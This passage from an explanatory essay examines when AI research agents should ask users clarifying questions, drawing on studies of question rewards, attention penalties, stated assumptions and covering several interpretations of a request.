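Developers could instead have a simulated user answer the agent's questions during training. If the agent asks a question on its fourth attempt, gets an answer and scores 0.9, its score after a 0.05 penalty for the interruption is 0.85. That is well above the new average of 0.59, so training makes the agent more likely to ask the question.

Researchers have tried rewarding agents directly for asking good questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question according to how much information the user's answer adds. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also considers whether the information affects the task and whether users can realistically provide it. Its small model matched GPT-5 on software tasks while asking 41 percent fewer questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that some tests penalise needless questions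 as well as failures to ask necessary ones.

### Reasons not to ask

A user who delegates research may not want to supervise it. Zhang and colleagues therefore give an agent a penalty of one point for every question it asks, plus up to one point if the question is hard to read and up to another if it was avoidable. They multiply the total by how much the user values their attention and subtract the result from the agent's score. They tested the penalty by having two annotators compare pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. The annotators usually found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring. Avoidable questions seemed to bother them most, while the length of the questions made little difference. But they were reading other people's conversations, so their ratings may not match how users feel when an agent interrupts them.

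In customer service, limiting agents to one to three questions reduced the attention their questions required by 36 to 73 percent and preserved 86 to 94 percent of the score. However, agents earned much of that score without asking anything, and the limits preserved only 49 to 80 percent of what the questions had added. In the research tasks, limits of one to eight questions reduced the attention required by only 16 percent and lowered the score by about 3 points, which was not worthwhile at the value the researchers placed on attention.

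The user may also be unable to answer. Taylor and Belkin expected this of people who turn to a search system, and the buyer may not have considered what she means by fraud. The three junior researchers often supplied the missing details only after reading an unsatisfactory answer. A quick first report may help such users more than a question, if they can tell what is wrong with it.

An agent can make that easier by stating its assumptions, for instance by writing at the top that it searched for criminal convictions and did not examine the accounts. In three of four comparisons in Wen and colleagues' experiment, reports that stated assumptions lost more of their score than reports from agents that noticed nothing missing. However, agents probably stated assumptions when requests were especially unclear. The grader also judged only whether the report met the original request, not whether a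 reader would notice the wrong assumption and try again. The experiment therefore doesn't show that stating assumptions is bad for users.

The agent could also cover every interpretation of the request. If a report on convictions, allegations and accounts would be worth $800 to the buyer whichever she had in mind, asking would gain her at most $200 instead of $400. She might even want all three. But the agents in Wen and colleagues' experiment could use their search and reading tools only 15 times per request, which would leave five uses for each interpretation. When DR Tulu had to interpret "a fungus", it discussed two kinds, and its score fell from 75 to 25 percent.

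A clarifying question can be easier to answer if the agent does a short search first. The agent might tell the buyer that it found no convictions, but that a former manager has accused the company of issuing false invoices. It could then ask whether to examine the accounts. She can decide that even if she could not have defined fraud at the start. If she doesn't reply, the agent can examine the accounts anyway and say at the top of the report that it did so without her answer.
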